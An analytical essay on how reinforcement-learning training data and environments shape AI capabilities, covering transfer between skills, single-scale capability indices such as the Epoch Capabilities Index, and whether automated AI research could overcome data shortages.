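If a lab uses the task in five training runs, the compute costs $2,400 in total. Mechanize argues that tasks and compute are complements, so a lab that saves money by buying poor tasks wastes the compute it spends on them. Mechanize builds environments, so it would benefit if labs paid more for them. A lab that runs its own chips may pay much less than $15 per million tokens. At a fifth of that price, the compute would cost $480, which is less than the price of many tasks.

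Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in the year starting September 2025. For comparison, Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. Transformer reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and mentions guesses that labs also use about 20% of their compute to generate data.

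A billion dollars would buy a million training tasks at $1,000 each, or 1,000 tasks for each of 1,000 skills. That would be plenty if skills carried over well, but thin coverage if a biologist's job alone contained dozens of small skills that each needed separate training.

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that the supply of human experts holds the work back, so money may not be the only limit. His company makes tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Writing these tasks takes specialists in attacking AI systems. Few good ones are available to hire, and McIntyre warns that companies that hurry will "just produce slop".

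One founder told Epoch AI that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Both accounts could be right, since many more people can judge a spreadsheet than can attack an AI system. Either way, doubling the budget doesn't immediately double the supply of good tasks.

### Signs of transfer in commercial models

To measure transfer directly, a researcher could train one copy of a model on 1,000 coding tasks, then count how many office tasks another copy must train on to reach the same score on office work. If the second copy needs 200, each coding task is worth 0.2 office tasks. This ratio is t in the earlier formula for a skill's effective stock of data. Both copies would need the same compute and the same limit on answer length, because a model that only learns to write longer answers may improve at both kinds of work.

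The evidence from commercial models is less clear. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI trained o1 on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. The model also did far better than GPT-4o on PhD-level science questions, so practice in maths and code seems to have carried over to science, though apparently not to personal writing. This may be because o1 learned habits, such as checking its steps, that help with any problem that has a definite answer. But OpenAI may have trained o1 on some science questions too, and part of the gain came from o1's longer answers.

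A founder of an environment company told Epoch AI that maths tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Another interviewee thought that the use of maths tasks might be shrinking. Labs pay for imitations of Slack, which they would have little reason to do if training on maths improved office work as much as training on office tasks does. But labs may be buying fewer maths tasks because models now solve most of them, in which case the decline would be weak evidence about transfer.

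### What people who train models report

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) interviewed three people who train models. Beren Millidge, now chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that RL already generalises in practice. When Patel asked what technical problem might still prevent superintelligence by 2036, Millidge described a lasting gap between simulation and reality, in which AI becomes extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or an environment but much less useful elsewhere. He thinks such a gap is unlikely.

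John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed that this could happen. He said new models amaze people and then start to seem dumb after about a month of use. Researchers keep running into the model's weakest abilities, such as judgement, so a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make them 100 times as productive.

According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese summary and partial translation of the conversation, Schulman said that training on the task you care about works reliably, but transfer is hard to predict. He also thinks the most important advances tend to come from transfer that nobody had good reason to expect. One of his examples is that training on tasks that are easy to score improved performance on tasks that are hard to score.

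Ashvin Nair, who worked on o1 and o3 at OpenAI and now leads model development at the coding company Cursor, is more sceptical. Web Directions' *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* summarises an interview from late 2025 in which he discusses how RL fails to generalise beyond the kinds of task used in training. He was also surprised by how little the real world changed after models reached gold-medal standard in a programming olympiad.

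Nair and Schulman may disagree less than it seems. A model trained on hundreds of kinds of task can become broadly useful even if each skill transfers only to closely related tasks, because fewer kinds of task are left out of its training.

It is also difficult to tell which stage of training produced an improvement. Before RL, many developers mid-train their models on carefully selected or generated data. Millidge estimates that mid-training on large amounts of generated reasoning takes a model about 80% of the way to its final form after RL. A broad improvement attributed to RL on coding may therefore come from mid-training data that covered many subjects.

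Training on some tasks can also make a model worse at others. Schulman said that models trained with RL keep reusing the same themes and character names in fiction, so practice at some tasks seems to have made their writing less varied. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the AI company Baseten, described models losing general abilities after hundreds of small rounds of fine-tuning on narrow work. He has found that RL causes less of this loss because it changes the model less, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.

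### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, allows a comparison between training with and without some of the data for exploiting software flaws. According to Maier, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at this skill as post-training grew, and traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the RL mix. Moonshot left both out of the released version's training but kept the general coding tasks.

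Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released, without the security data | 81% |
| K3.1 Pro trained with the security data | 90.5% |

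The released model kept most of the improvement over K3, probably because of its training in programming. Leaving out the security data still doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, so the data mattered more than one might guess from a drop of 9.5 points.

The comparison with K3 isn't a controlled test of transfer, because Moonshot also changed the amount of compute and many other kinds of training data. K3's pretraining had probably covered hacking already. Some of the remaining coding tasks may also teach hacking indirectly, since repairing a memory error involves learning about the same flaw an attacker would exploit. Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro is cleaner, but it measures the effect of the security data rather than the coding tasks. A controlled test would give one copy of K3 extra training on coding alone and compare it with another copy given the same amount of extra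 training on something unrelated.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on the company's own test of long programming projects, only about 5 points more than K3. If better programming explains the jump in hacking, then a modest improvement in programming led to a huge improvement in hacking. This is possible, because an exploit fails if any step is wrong, so a slightly more reliable model might complete many more of them. The jump could also mean that some hacking data remained in the training mix.

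In Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, by contrast, filtered models scored around chance on medical exams. They removed medical text from pretraining, whereas Moonshot removed security data only from later stages. Perhaps RL on related tasks helps a model use knowledge it already has but can't supply knowledge it never had. This explanation is only a guess, because the skills and model sizes also differ.

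### Learning on the job

Transfer from training would matter less if a model could learn a new job while doing it. *EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed team, studies this using 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Recorded expert effort averages 57 hours per task. Agents get at least 12 hours and can test their work and submit it to a separate judge for scores or comments during that time.

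The team ran five models three times on each task and averaged the best score each had reached so far. The averages followed an S-shaped curve like the one Khatri and colleagues fitted to RL training, but here the models learned from feedback within a single run, without further training. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted scores in the remaining hours with a typical error of less than one point.

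Much of the smoothness comes from how performance was measured. A best-so-far score can only rise, and averaging over 134 tasks removes most of the irregularities. On individual tasks, the agents' scores had long plateaus and sudden jumps. O'Neill described a similar pattern in RL training, where a model's success rate on one task can go from 0.5% to 90% while the average over many tasks rises steadily.

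The team also checked whether agents were learning or getting lucky after many tries. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour attempts. Its accumulated experience therefore raised its score by about 7 points over starting again.

Newer models also learn faster. The team chose 18 tasks on which models made similar first attempts, then measured how much each model improved in two hours. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, improved about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025, and the team estimates that the gain doubles roughly every three months. The similar first attempts make it less likely that the newer models simply knew more at the start. However, their developers may have trained them on similar tasks with similar feedback, so the trend could reflect practice at this kind of work rather than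 a general ability to learn.

Learning also slowed within a day, whereas a new employee usually keeps improving for months. Across all the tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours, 50.9 after ten and 51.3 after twelve.

In *EdgeBench*, an agent starts each task without what it learned on earlier ones, so the benchmark doesn't measure transfer between tasks. Researchers could test transfer by having an agent complete ten legal tasks and checking whether it then learns an eleventh faster than a fresh copy does.

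Models with similar average scores can perform quite differently on particular types of work. GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 scored 39.3 and 37.4 overall, but GPT-5.4 led by 40.8 to 24.6 in formal mathematics and trailed by 38.8 to 43.5 in professional work. The exact gaps are uncertain because there were only 13 mathematics tasks and 19 professional ones.

### How much transfer a single curve needs

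A single curve that holds for every possible mix of training tasks would realistically require complete transfer, meaning that training on any task improves every skill equally. Suppose that a coding task is worth half an office task for improving office work. For the single curve to hold, a coding task would also have to be worth half an office task for improving coding. Office tasks would then improve coding twice as much as coding tasks do, which is implausible.

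Forecasters can accept some error, so a rough curve needs much less. Suppose two developers each have 1,000 training tasks. One has 900 coding tasks and 100 office tasks, and the other has the reverse. The table shows their effective stocks of office data for different values of t, assuming that each tenfold increase in data adds 20 points to a model's score:

| Value of t | Coding-heavy developer | Office-heavy developer | Gap in office score |
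|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 550 | 950 | 5 points |
| 0.1 | 190 | 910 | 14 points |
| 0.01 | 109 | 901 | 18 points |
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 19 points |

If t is around a half, a forecaster who ignores the mix is off by a few points, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in these forecasts. If t is a tenth, the error reaches most of its maximum size.

The evidence so far doesn't give a value for t. Moonshot's results suggest that t is well above zero between programming and hacking, and o1's results suggest the same between maths and science. The skills in each pair are closely related, and a computer or an answer key can check the answers. For creative writing, the reports range from no benefit to some harm. Most office work lies between hacking and fiction, and there t could be high enough for a single curve, or far too low for one.

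This question matters more now because labs are buying many more office tasks for RL, whereas nearly all RL tasks used to be maths and code. If t is low, models will improve at office work faster than you would predict from their total compute, and a forecaster who relies on one curve may mistake this for a general acceleration.

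## Whether model abilities line up on one scale

Outsiders rarely know which tasks a developer trained its model on, so they can't measure transfer in commercial models directly. But they can use test scores to check the one-score claim, which is that a single ability lies behind most of those scores. If that is true, a model that beats another at mathematics should usually beat it at programming and chemistry too, and forecasters could place every model on one scale.

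### Finding a common factor in a table of scores

The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA). It replaces the columns of a table with weighted sums of those columns, called components. The first component is the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models, the second captures as much as possible of the variation that remains, and so on. Suppose four models take two tests:

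| Model | Maths | Programming | Average | Programming minus maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 25 | +10 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 25 | −10 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 75 | +10 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 75 | −10 |

PCA gives the two tests equal weight in the first component, so that component is the average of the two scores in different units. It accounts for 96% of the variation, and the difference between the tests accounts for the other 4%. Someone who used a model's average to predict its two scores would be off by only 5 points on each.

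Without A and B, the difference between the tests accounts for all of the variation, because C and D have the same average. This is true even though the abilities of C and D haven't changed. The average looked so important because the full table mixed two weak models with two strong ones.

There is a simple formula for the case where K tests all have the same correlation r with one another and the analyst puts their scores on a common scale:

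first component's share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

A correlation of 1 means scores on one test perfectly predict scores on another, and 0 means they don't help predict them. In the table with all four models, the correlation is 0.92, which gives the share of 96%.

### Families that turn compute into different abilities

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. A family is a set of models that share a training recipe but differ in size, such as Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, mathematics, programming and tasks in several languages.

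The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. Every benchmark contributes to the first, so Ruan and colleagues call it general capability. The second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

Predictions from the first component can have large errors even when it explains 80% of the variance. Variance is measured in squared distances, so the unexplained 20% corresponds to a typical error of the square root of 0.2, or about 45%, of the typical distance between a score and the average. If scores usually lie about 20 points from the average, a prediction from the first component alone will usually be off by about 9 points.

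Within each family, the first component rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, which explained more than 90% of the variation. The other components mostly did the same, though less closely. For component k, the relationship is:

Sₖ = θₖ log C + νₖ

Sₖ is a model's position on the component and C is its training compute. The slope θₖ and the starting point νₖ differ between families, so the same compute can buy different levels of capability. Three models from Ruan and colleagues' data had nearly equal compute:

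| Benchmark | OPT-66B (7.1e22 FLOP) | Llama 2 7B (8.4e22 FLOP) | StarCoderBase (9.3e22 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 27% | 44% | 32% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 76% | 78% | 47% |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 70% | 74% | 56% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1% | 13% | 34% |

Llama 2 7B used only 18% more compute than OPT-66B but did better on every benchmark. A forecaster can allow for this by giving the Llama 2 family a compute multiplier. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points and one family starts 5 points above another, its multiplier is 10^(5/10), or about 3.2. For two families with the same slopes, the general rule is:

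log multiplier = (νₖ of the first family − νₖ of the second) / θₖ

One multiplier per family is enough only if this ratio is the same for every component. It is far from the same for StarCoderBase, which was trained specifically on code. StarCoderBase scored 34% on programming, compared with 30% for Llama 2 70B, which used nine times as much compute. But on HellaSwag, which tests understanding of everyday situations, StarCoderBase did slightly worse than Pythia-1B, a general-purpose model that scored 50% with about a fiftieth of the compute. StarCoderBase's multiplier is therefore more than 9 for programming, relative to Llama 2, and less than 1/50 for everyday situations, relative to Pythia. Llama 2 and Pythia also differ in efficiency, but hardly by enough to explain a difference of more than 400-fold.

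Ruan and colleagues conclude that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities. StarCoderBase's results are consistent with this because the paper measures efficiency separately for each component of capability. With three components, each family has three slopes and three starting points.

Ruan and colleagues' method predicted performance well. They fitted it to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, then used it to predict how 30 larger models would do, including on arithmetic and word puzzles that earlier researchers thought models learned suddenly and unpredictably. Predictions based on the components had much smaller errors than those based on training compute. Using only weaker models, Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's scores on tests of acting independently. Programming ability mattered a great deal in these tests.

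To make the results easier to read, they converted each prediction into the compute a Llama 2 model would need to do equally well, which is effective compute with Llama 2 as the reference method. However, the conversion uses weights fitted separately to each target task, so each model has a separate value of effective compute for each task. For example, a model that is strong in programming gets a higher value when the target is acting independently than when it is common sense.

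### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score, using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method can compare old and new models even though they are rarely tested on the same benchmarks, since models soon reach the top of most of them. The original dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

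The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, c, and the benchmark's difficulty, d:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(c − d)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability c equals the benchmark's difficulty d. The slope α determines how quickly scores change with capability around that point. For example, Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, while one at 140 should score 39% and 25%. Estimating all the capabilities and difficulties together lets analysts compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model through the models and benchmarks that connect them.

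This step uses no information about compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* brings compute in afterwards with a second equation:

c = k log F + b

Capability is modeled as k ln(F) + b, where F is training compute, k is the capability gained from each unit increase in ln(F), and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb, developers need only 1/e^(Δb/k) as much compute for the same capability. On the original scale, b rose by about 0.297 a year among leading models, and k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models. Δb/k is therefore about 1.8 a year, which corresponds to an efficiency gain of about sixfold each year.

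But k was 0.18 for the first Llama models, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. The Llama 2 value gives an annual gain of about fourfold, and the Llama 3.1 value about 20-fold. The original study has no explanation for the low Llama 3.1 value. If k really changes from one generation to the next, better methods do more than raise b, and their gains vary with scale, as the transformer's did.

The index, a single number for each model, predicts individual benchmark scores fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. It also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which were not used in the fit, while individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%. The time-horizon result is better evidence for a common scale than a good fit to the index's own data, but it isn't conclusive because time horizons and the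 index both rise with release date.

In a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry describe a Bayesian version of the index. It gives a range of plausible values, rather than one best estimate, for each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI publishes the average and a 90% credible interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale, so neither has an interval. The index currently covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

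The new intervals describe how uncertain a model's position on the scale is, assuming that there is one scale. The equation still gives each model a single capability. If a model does better than expected on programming and worse on mathematics, the new method treats both differences as noise, even if they come from a deliberate decision to train it on code. The distances between models also depend on the equation. Epoch AI treats a rise from 100 to 110 as equal to one from 140 to 150 because of the S-shaped curve it chose, and no experiment has confirmed that the two are equal.

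### How well benchmarks agree

Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks in pairs, checking whether they rank models in the same order. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

If scores follow roughly a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that two benchmarks rank two randomly chosen models in the same order about 75% of the time. At 0.79, they do so about 80% of the time. Agreement is therefore only slightly higher when both benchmarks test coding, which is good evidence for a common factor among these models. But a 75% rate still leaves many pairs in which the model that is better at coding is worse at math, and forecasters most often want to compare models that are close together, where disagreement is more likely.

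In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for patterns in how models' relative scores differed between benchmarks. The first principal component gave positive weight to all the benchmarks and accounted for about half of the variation, much less than in Ruan and colleagues' data. He compared the later components with those from random tables of the same shape. Only the second was large enough that it might not be due to chance, and it was borderline.

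The second component gives positive weight to tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weight to tests of video, vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's recognised this pattern as typical of Anthropic's Claude models, which had the five highest scores on the component. The five lowest-scoring models all came from OpenAI. Burnham had to fill in many missing scores from similar results, which may have made the data look simpler than it is.

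He describes two worlds that could produce the large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve everything at once. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one. He considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

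More recent models show a similar split. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports these scores for two of them:

| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 166 | 164 |
| Mathematics | 170 | not the record holder |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* estimates a model's capability in each subject from that subject's benchmarks alone, keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the main index. A subject score can rest on as few as two benchmarks, so gaps of a few points may be partly due to chance. Epoch AI also scales the scores to rise at the same overall pace in every subject, so they can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at programming.

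If the scores are taken at face value, GPT-6 Astra is 6 points better at mathematics than at software engineering. At the index's recent growth of 15 points a year, that is nearly five months of progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling compute adds about 4.5 points, so the model's effective compute would be about 2.5 times higher if estimated from its mathematics score than from its software engineering score. That difference is enough to change which company leads, but it is a small error in a forecast that covers several orders of magnitude. It is also far smaller than the gap for StarCoderBase, whose developers weren't trying to make a general-purpose model.

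### Adding people to the scale

A single scale works much worse when it includes people. Most people solve nearly all the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on PhD-level science questions, while many AI models do well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles. The index's equation can't represent this pattern, because it gives whoever has the higher capability a higher expected score on every benchmark.

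In 2026, researchers extended the index to four abilities and added nine groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark has its own weights on the four abilities, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- **Fluid intelligence:** abstract and visual puzzles.
- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning:** chemistry, biology and physics questions, and hard mathematics.
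- **Agentic capabilities:** long tasks such as software projects and freelance work.
- **Legacy question answering:** older tests of reading and common sense.

The best AI models outscored every human group in science. They roughly matched skilled generalists on long tasks, and probably scored between average adults and experts on puzzles. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than the one-ability version, although some of that improvement probably came from handling the human scores better.

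The data are not enough to determine how many abilities there are or what they consist of. The researchers had only about 6% of the possible scores, and at first their repeated runs split between two different sets of abilities. The runs converged on one set only after they assumed that experts do at least as well as ordinary people on every ability and that new releases in a line of models tend to improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The fourth ability may mainly separate models by when people tested them rather than by what they can do, because the benchmarks that define it are old and nobody has run them on the latest models.

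A related problem is that PCA gives no reason to think its components correspond to separate faculties in a model. In the table of models A to D, "average" and "difference" contain exactly the same information as "maths" and "programming". PCA selects the first pair because the average captures more of the variation between models than either score does alone.

An automation curve can still be valid even though different tasks are difficult for AI models and for people, because it only requires that models learn tasks in a predictable order. The difference is a bigger problem for someone who sees a model match PhD students on a science test and concludes that it can do a PhD student's job.

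### Comparing models of the same age

When psychologists give people a varied set of mental tests, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that it accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 AI models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science.

This doesn't mean that AI has a more general intelligence than people do, because psychologists usually compare people of similar ages, while Krakauer's models came out over several years of rapid progress. Testing children from 5 to 18 together would also produce a much larger common factor, since older children do better at nearly everything. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in each benchmark. When Krakauer removed this trend, the first component's share fell to 77%, and all ten correlations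 between the benchmarks remained positive, averaging 0.71.

So release dates inflate the common factor but don't account for all of it. The rest could come from model size, since a developer may release a large and a small model in the same month, and the large one will usually be better at everything.

Krakauer also divided the models into periods, using four of the benchmarks:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
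|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He suggests that models became more specialised once developers began making reasoning models. That is plausible, since RL on selected tasks could improve some skills more than others. But the last figure comes from only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways. The first component therefore has to account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random, and usually for much more. When Krakauer added models one at a time without dropping the older ones, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

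He then subtracted the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations among the leftovers were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one. Most of this effect comes from the subtraction itself. The first component is close to an average of the five tests, so a model that scores above its own average on some tests must score below it on others. With five tests and equally large leftovers, the average correlation has to be −1/4, regardless of the models' abilities.

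The correlation stayed positive between competition mathematics and PhD-level science, and between school mathematics and programming. Models may therefore have somewhat separate strengths in difficult reasoning and in carrying out familiar steps, though 19 models are too few to be confident.

### How separate skills can produce one factor

Even a large common factor among models of the same age wouldn't show that skills carry over. Suppose that they don't carry over at all, and a developer has to buy separate data for each of five skills. A developer with more money buys more of everything. Differences in budget move all five scores up or down together, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Developers also have different priorities, which add an independent standard deviation of 8 points to each score. The correlation between any two tests is:

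r = 20² / (20² + 8²) = 0.86

With five tests, the first component's share is 89%, close to Krakauer's 90%. An analyst who saw only the scores would infer a strong general ability, even though the models have five unrelated skills.

If model abilities correlate because developers improve them all together, a single capability index would be useful until a developer changed its priorities. If a developer spent its next billion dollars entirely on legal data, the old correlations would wrongly predict that its models would get better at programming too.

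The choice of benchmarks also makes abilities look more alike. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable and widely used, and that models haven't yet mastered. Researchers have little reason to keep running a test on which every model scores zero, and a test on which every model scores 100% can't be used to compare them. The index also accepts a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The remaining tests mostly cover skills that models partly have, which are likely to be the skills developers are working on. Work that all models did equally badly would contribute nothing to the components, however much of the economy depended on it.

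Highly specialised models can score low even if they are excellent in their own field. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that makers of open models train for well-known benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* adds that a recent speed-up in several measures may be less general than it looks, because the measures lean towards programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning.

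Leading the index may not mean that a model can do real work well enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two at the top of the index. However, one organisation's tasks are a small sample, and another employer might set a lower standard.

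Burnham proposes testing models on something unusual that developers haven't trained for, then checking whether the results follow the general factor. If they did, that would be much better evidence for the deep world than another correlation between familiar benchmarks. Such a test is difficult to design because outsiders don't know what developers have trained for.

A developer could avoid this problem by running the test of transfer described earlier, in which copies of one model train on different RL tasks. The copies would have the same age, size and budget, which would remove the main reasons for their scores to rise and fall together. If each copy scored highest on the kinds of tasks it had trained on, the gaps between their scores would show how much a forecaster loses by using one number.

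## Whether automated AI research could remove shortages of data and training environments

If models' abilities are uneven because developers have bought data for only some skills, automated researchers might even them out by building the missing training tasks or designing models that need far fewer of them. Davidson expects this to work, with some delays. Reed doubts that a system confined to a data centre can produce the experience it lacks.

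### Davidson's three phases

In his September 2026 report for Forethought, Davidson divides future progress into three phases and asks how a shortage of data would affect each.

At first, developers keep scaling up their models until AI matches people at AI research, and Davidson thinks a lack of data could cause a real delay at this stage. The internet has plenty of code but little that teaches research taste, and skills learned through RL still seem to transfer poorly. If transfer stays poor, developers may need separate data for most parts of the research process. They could record researchers' screens or build environments for one research task after another.

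Davidson expects shortages of data and training environments to cause less trouble in the next stage, the software intelligence explosion, because the work that AI has to learn happens inside the company developing it. If a model designs bad experiments, its developer can see exactly where they go wrong and write training tasks to fix the problem.

He also doubts that the explosion would need ever more data. Software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments. The experiments still need compute, which may limit progress more than data does.

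In the last phase, AI spreads through the rest of the economy. During the explosion, developers will have trained it mainly for AI research and related skills, such as programming and mathematics, so it won't know how to do most jobs. Davidson thinks it will learn them quickly, because by then automated researchers will have found learning algorithms that need no more data than people do.

### Data better than anything people have made

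Today's developers improve their data largely by drawing on human skill. They filter out bad web pages and pay experts for demonstrations. According to reports that Davidson cites, OpenAI hired former investment bankers to build financial models for training. Even an environment in which a model must rebuild a complicated program relies on the work of the people who wrote the original.

Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get in these ways. To go beyond it, AI has to make better examples than any it has seen. It could think about a problem for a long time, save the improved answer, and train the next model to produce answers of that quality quickly. This takes compute that researchers also want for experiments, so Davidson expects progress to slow when data reaches the ceiling.

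He doesn't expect it to stop, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. RL already takes models past human level in some fields. The argument is strong for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof that no person could have written, but much weaker for business strategy, where it may take years to find out whether a plan was good.

Davidson adds that data has been getting closer to the ceiling for some time. If progress hasn't slowed in the fields where data is closest to the ceiling, the effect is probably small. But developers have worked hardest on fields where answers are easy to check, so their experience in those fields may be a poor guide to others.

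### New techniques that nobody has written about

Automated researchers would also have to adapt to their own discoveries. Davidson's analysis starts when a company's AIs, working without people, would make about as much research progress as its human researchers would without modern AI. He expects those AIs to be faster and more numerous than people but worse at learning from a few examples.

AI models need a very large number of examples to learn something, and they make up for this weakness with a huge amount of human writing. A model learns about the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that use it. When AI invents a replacement, none of that material will exist for the new technique. A few AI-written papers won't be enough, so the new technique could make AI worse at research just when it should be making AI better. Davidson calls this effect the "paradigm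 tax".

AI could make up for a shortage of training data about new techniques by writing the missing tutorials and code, or by finding better ways to learn. Either would take time and compute. A company could also stick to techniques its models already understand, but then it might miss the best ones. Davidson would be surprised if all these data problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

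### Whether a constant handicap can prevent acceleration

Davidson mainly argues that these problems make every step harder by about the same amount, so if each step would otherwise have been quicker than the last, it still will be.

This is correct if the handicap multiplies the length of every step by the same number. Suppose the first step takes 12 months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before. The table shows what happens to the first four steps, in months, under different assumptions about data:

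| Effect of the data shortage | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18.0 | 12.6 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| Steps take 50% longer from step 2 onwards | 12.0 | 12.6 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| The delay factor starts at 1.5 and grows by 50% a step | 18.0 | 18.9 | 19.8 | 20.8 |
| Every step takes two extra months | 14.0 | 10.4 | 7.9 | 6.1 |

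With a constant 50% handicap, the steps keep getting shorter at the same rate. If the handicap begins at step 2, when data reaches the human-quality ceiling, progress seems to stall for a year before it speeds up again. This matches Davidson's prediction of a one-time slowdown.

A growing handicap is different. If q is the length of each step relative to the one before, and h is the growth in the handicap from one step to the next, progress accelerates only if:

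q × h < 1

In the fourth row, q is 0.7 and h is 1.5. Their product is 1.05, so each step is slower than the last. In models of an explosion, a handicap that grows this way amounts to a lower r, the returns to software research.

Davidson expects h to be close to 1 because humans have written nothing about any new technique, so the tenth should be about as hard to master as the second. Later techniques could even be easier, since a company that finds a more sample-efficient way to learn would need much less data for every later technique. But each new technique may also make more of the old human writing irrelevant, and better work may be harder to check. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

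The last row describes a handicap that Davidson's argument doesn't cover. If every step needs two months of results from outside the data centre, progress can accelerate for a while, but no step can take less than two months. This limit is unlikely to matter for an algorithm that a company can test on its own computers, but matters a lot for a product that has to be tested on customers.

### Learning algorithms that transfer

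For the last phase, Davidson relies on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. His examples are AlphaZero, which learned both chess and Go, and the transformer, which researchers developed for text and later used for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, human brains can learn string theory even though they evolved among hunters.

He suggests that automated researchers develop a learning algorithm on coding and mathematics, then test it on very different digital tasks, such as playing World of Warcraft or using specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. An algorithm that learned all of these quickly would probably learn many physical jobs too. He also points out that humans did not evolve to do office work, whereas AI companies would be looking for algorithms that transfer.

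Davidson thinks researchers could get such an algorithm by improving ordinary training, inventing something new, or improving in-context learning, where a model learns a skill from its input without changing its parameters. In-context learning is already far more sample-efficient than training, but Davidson expects it to need a form of memory that stores a model's internal representations as well as words.

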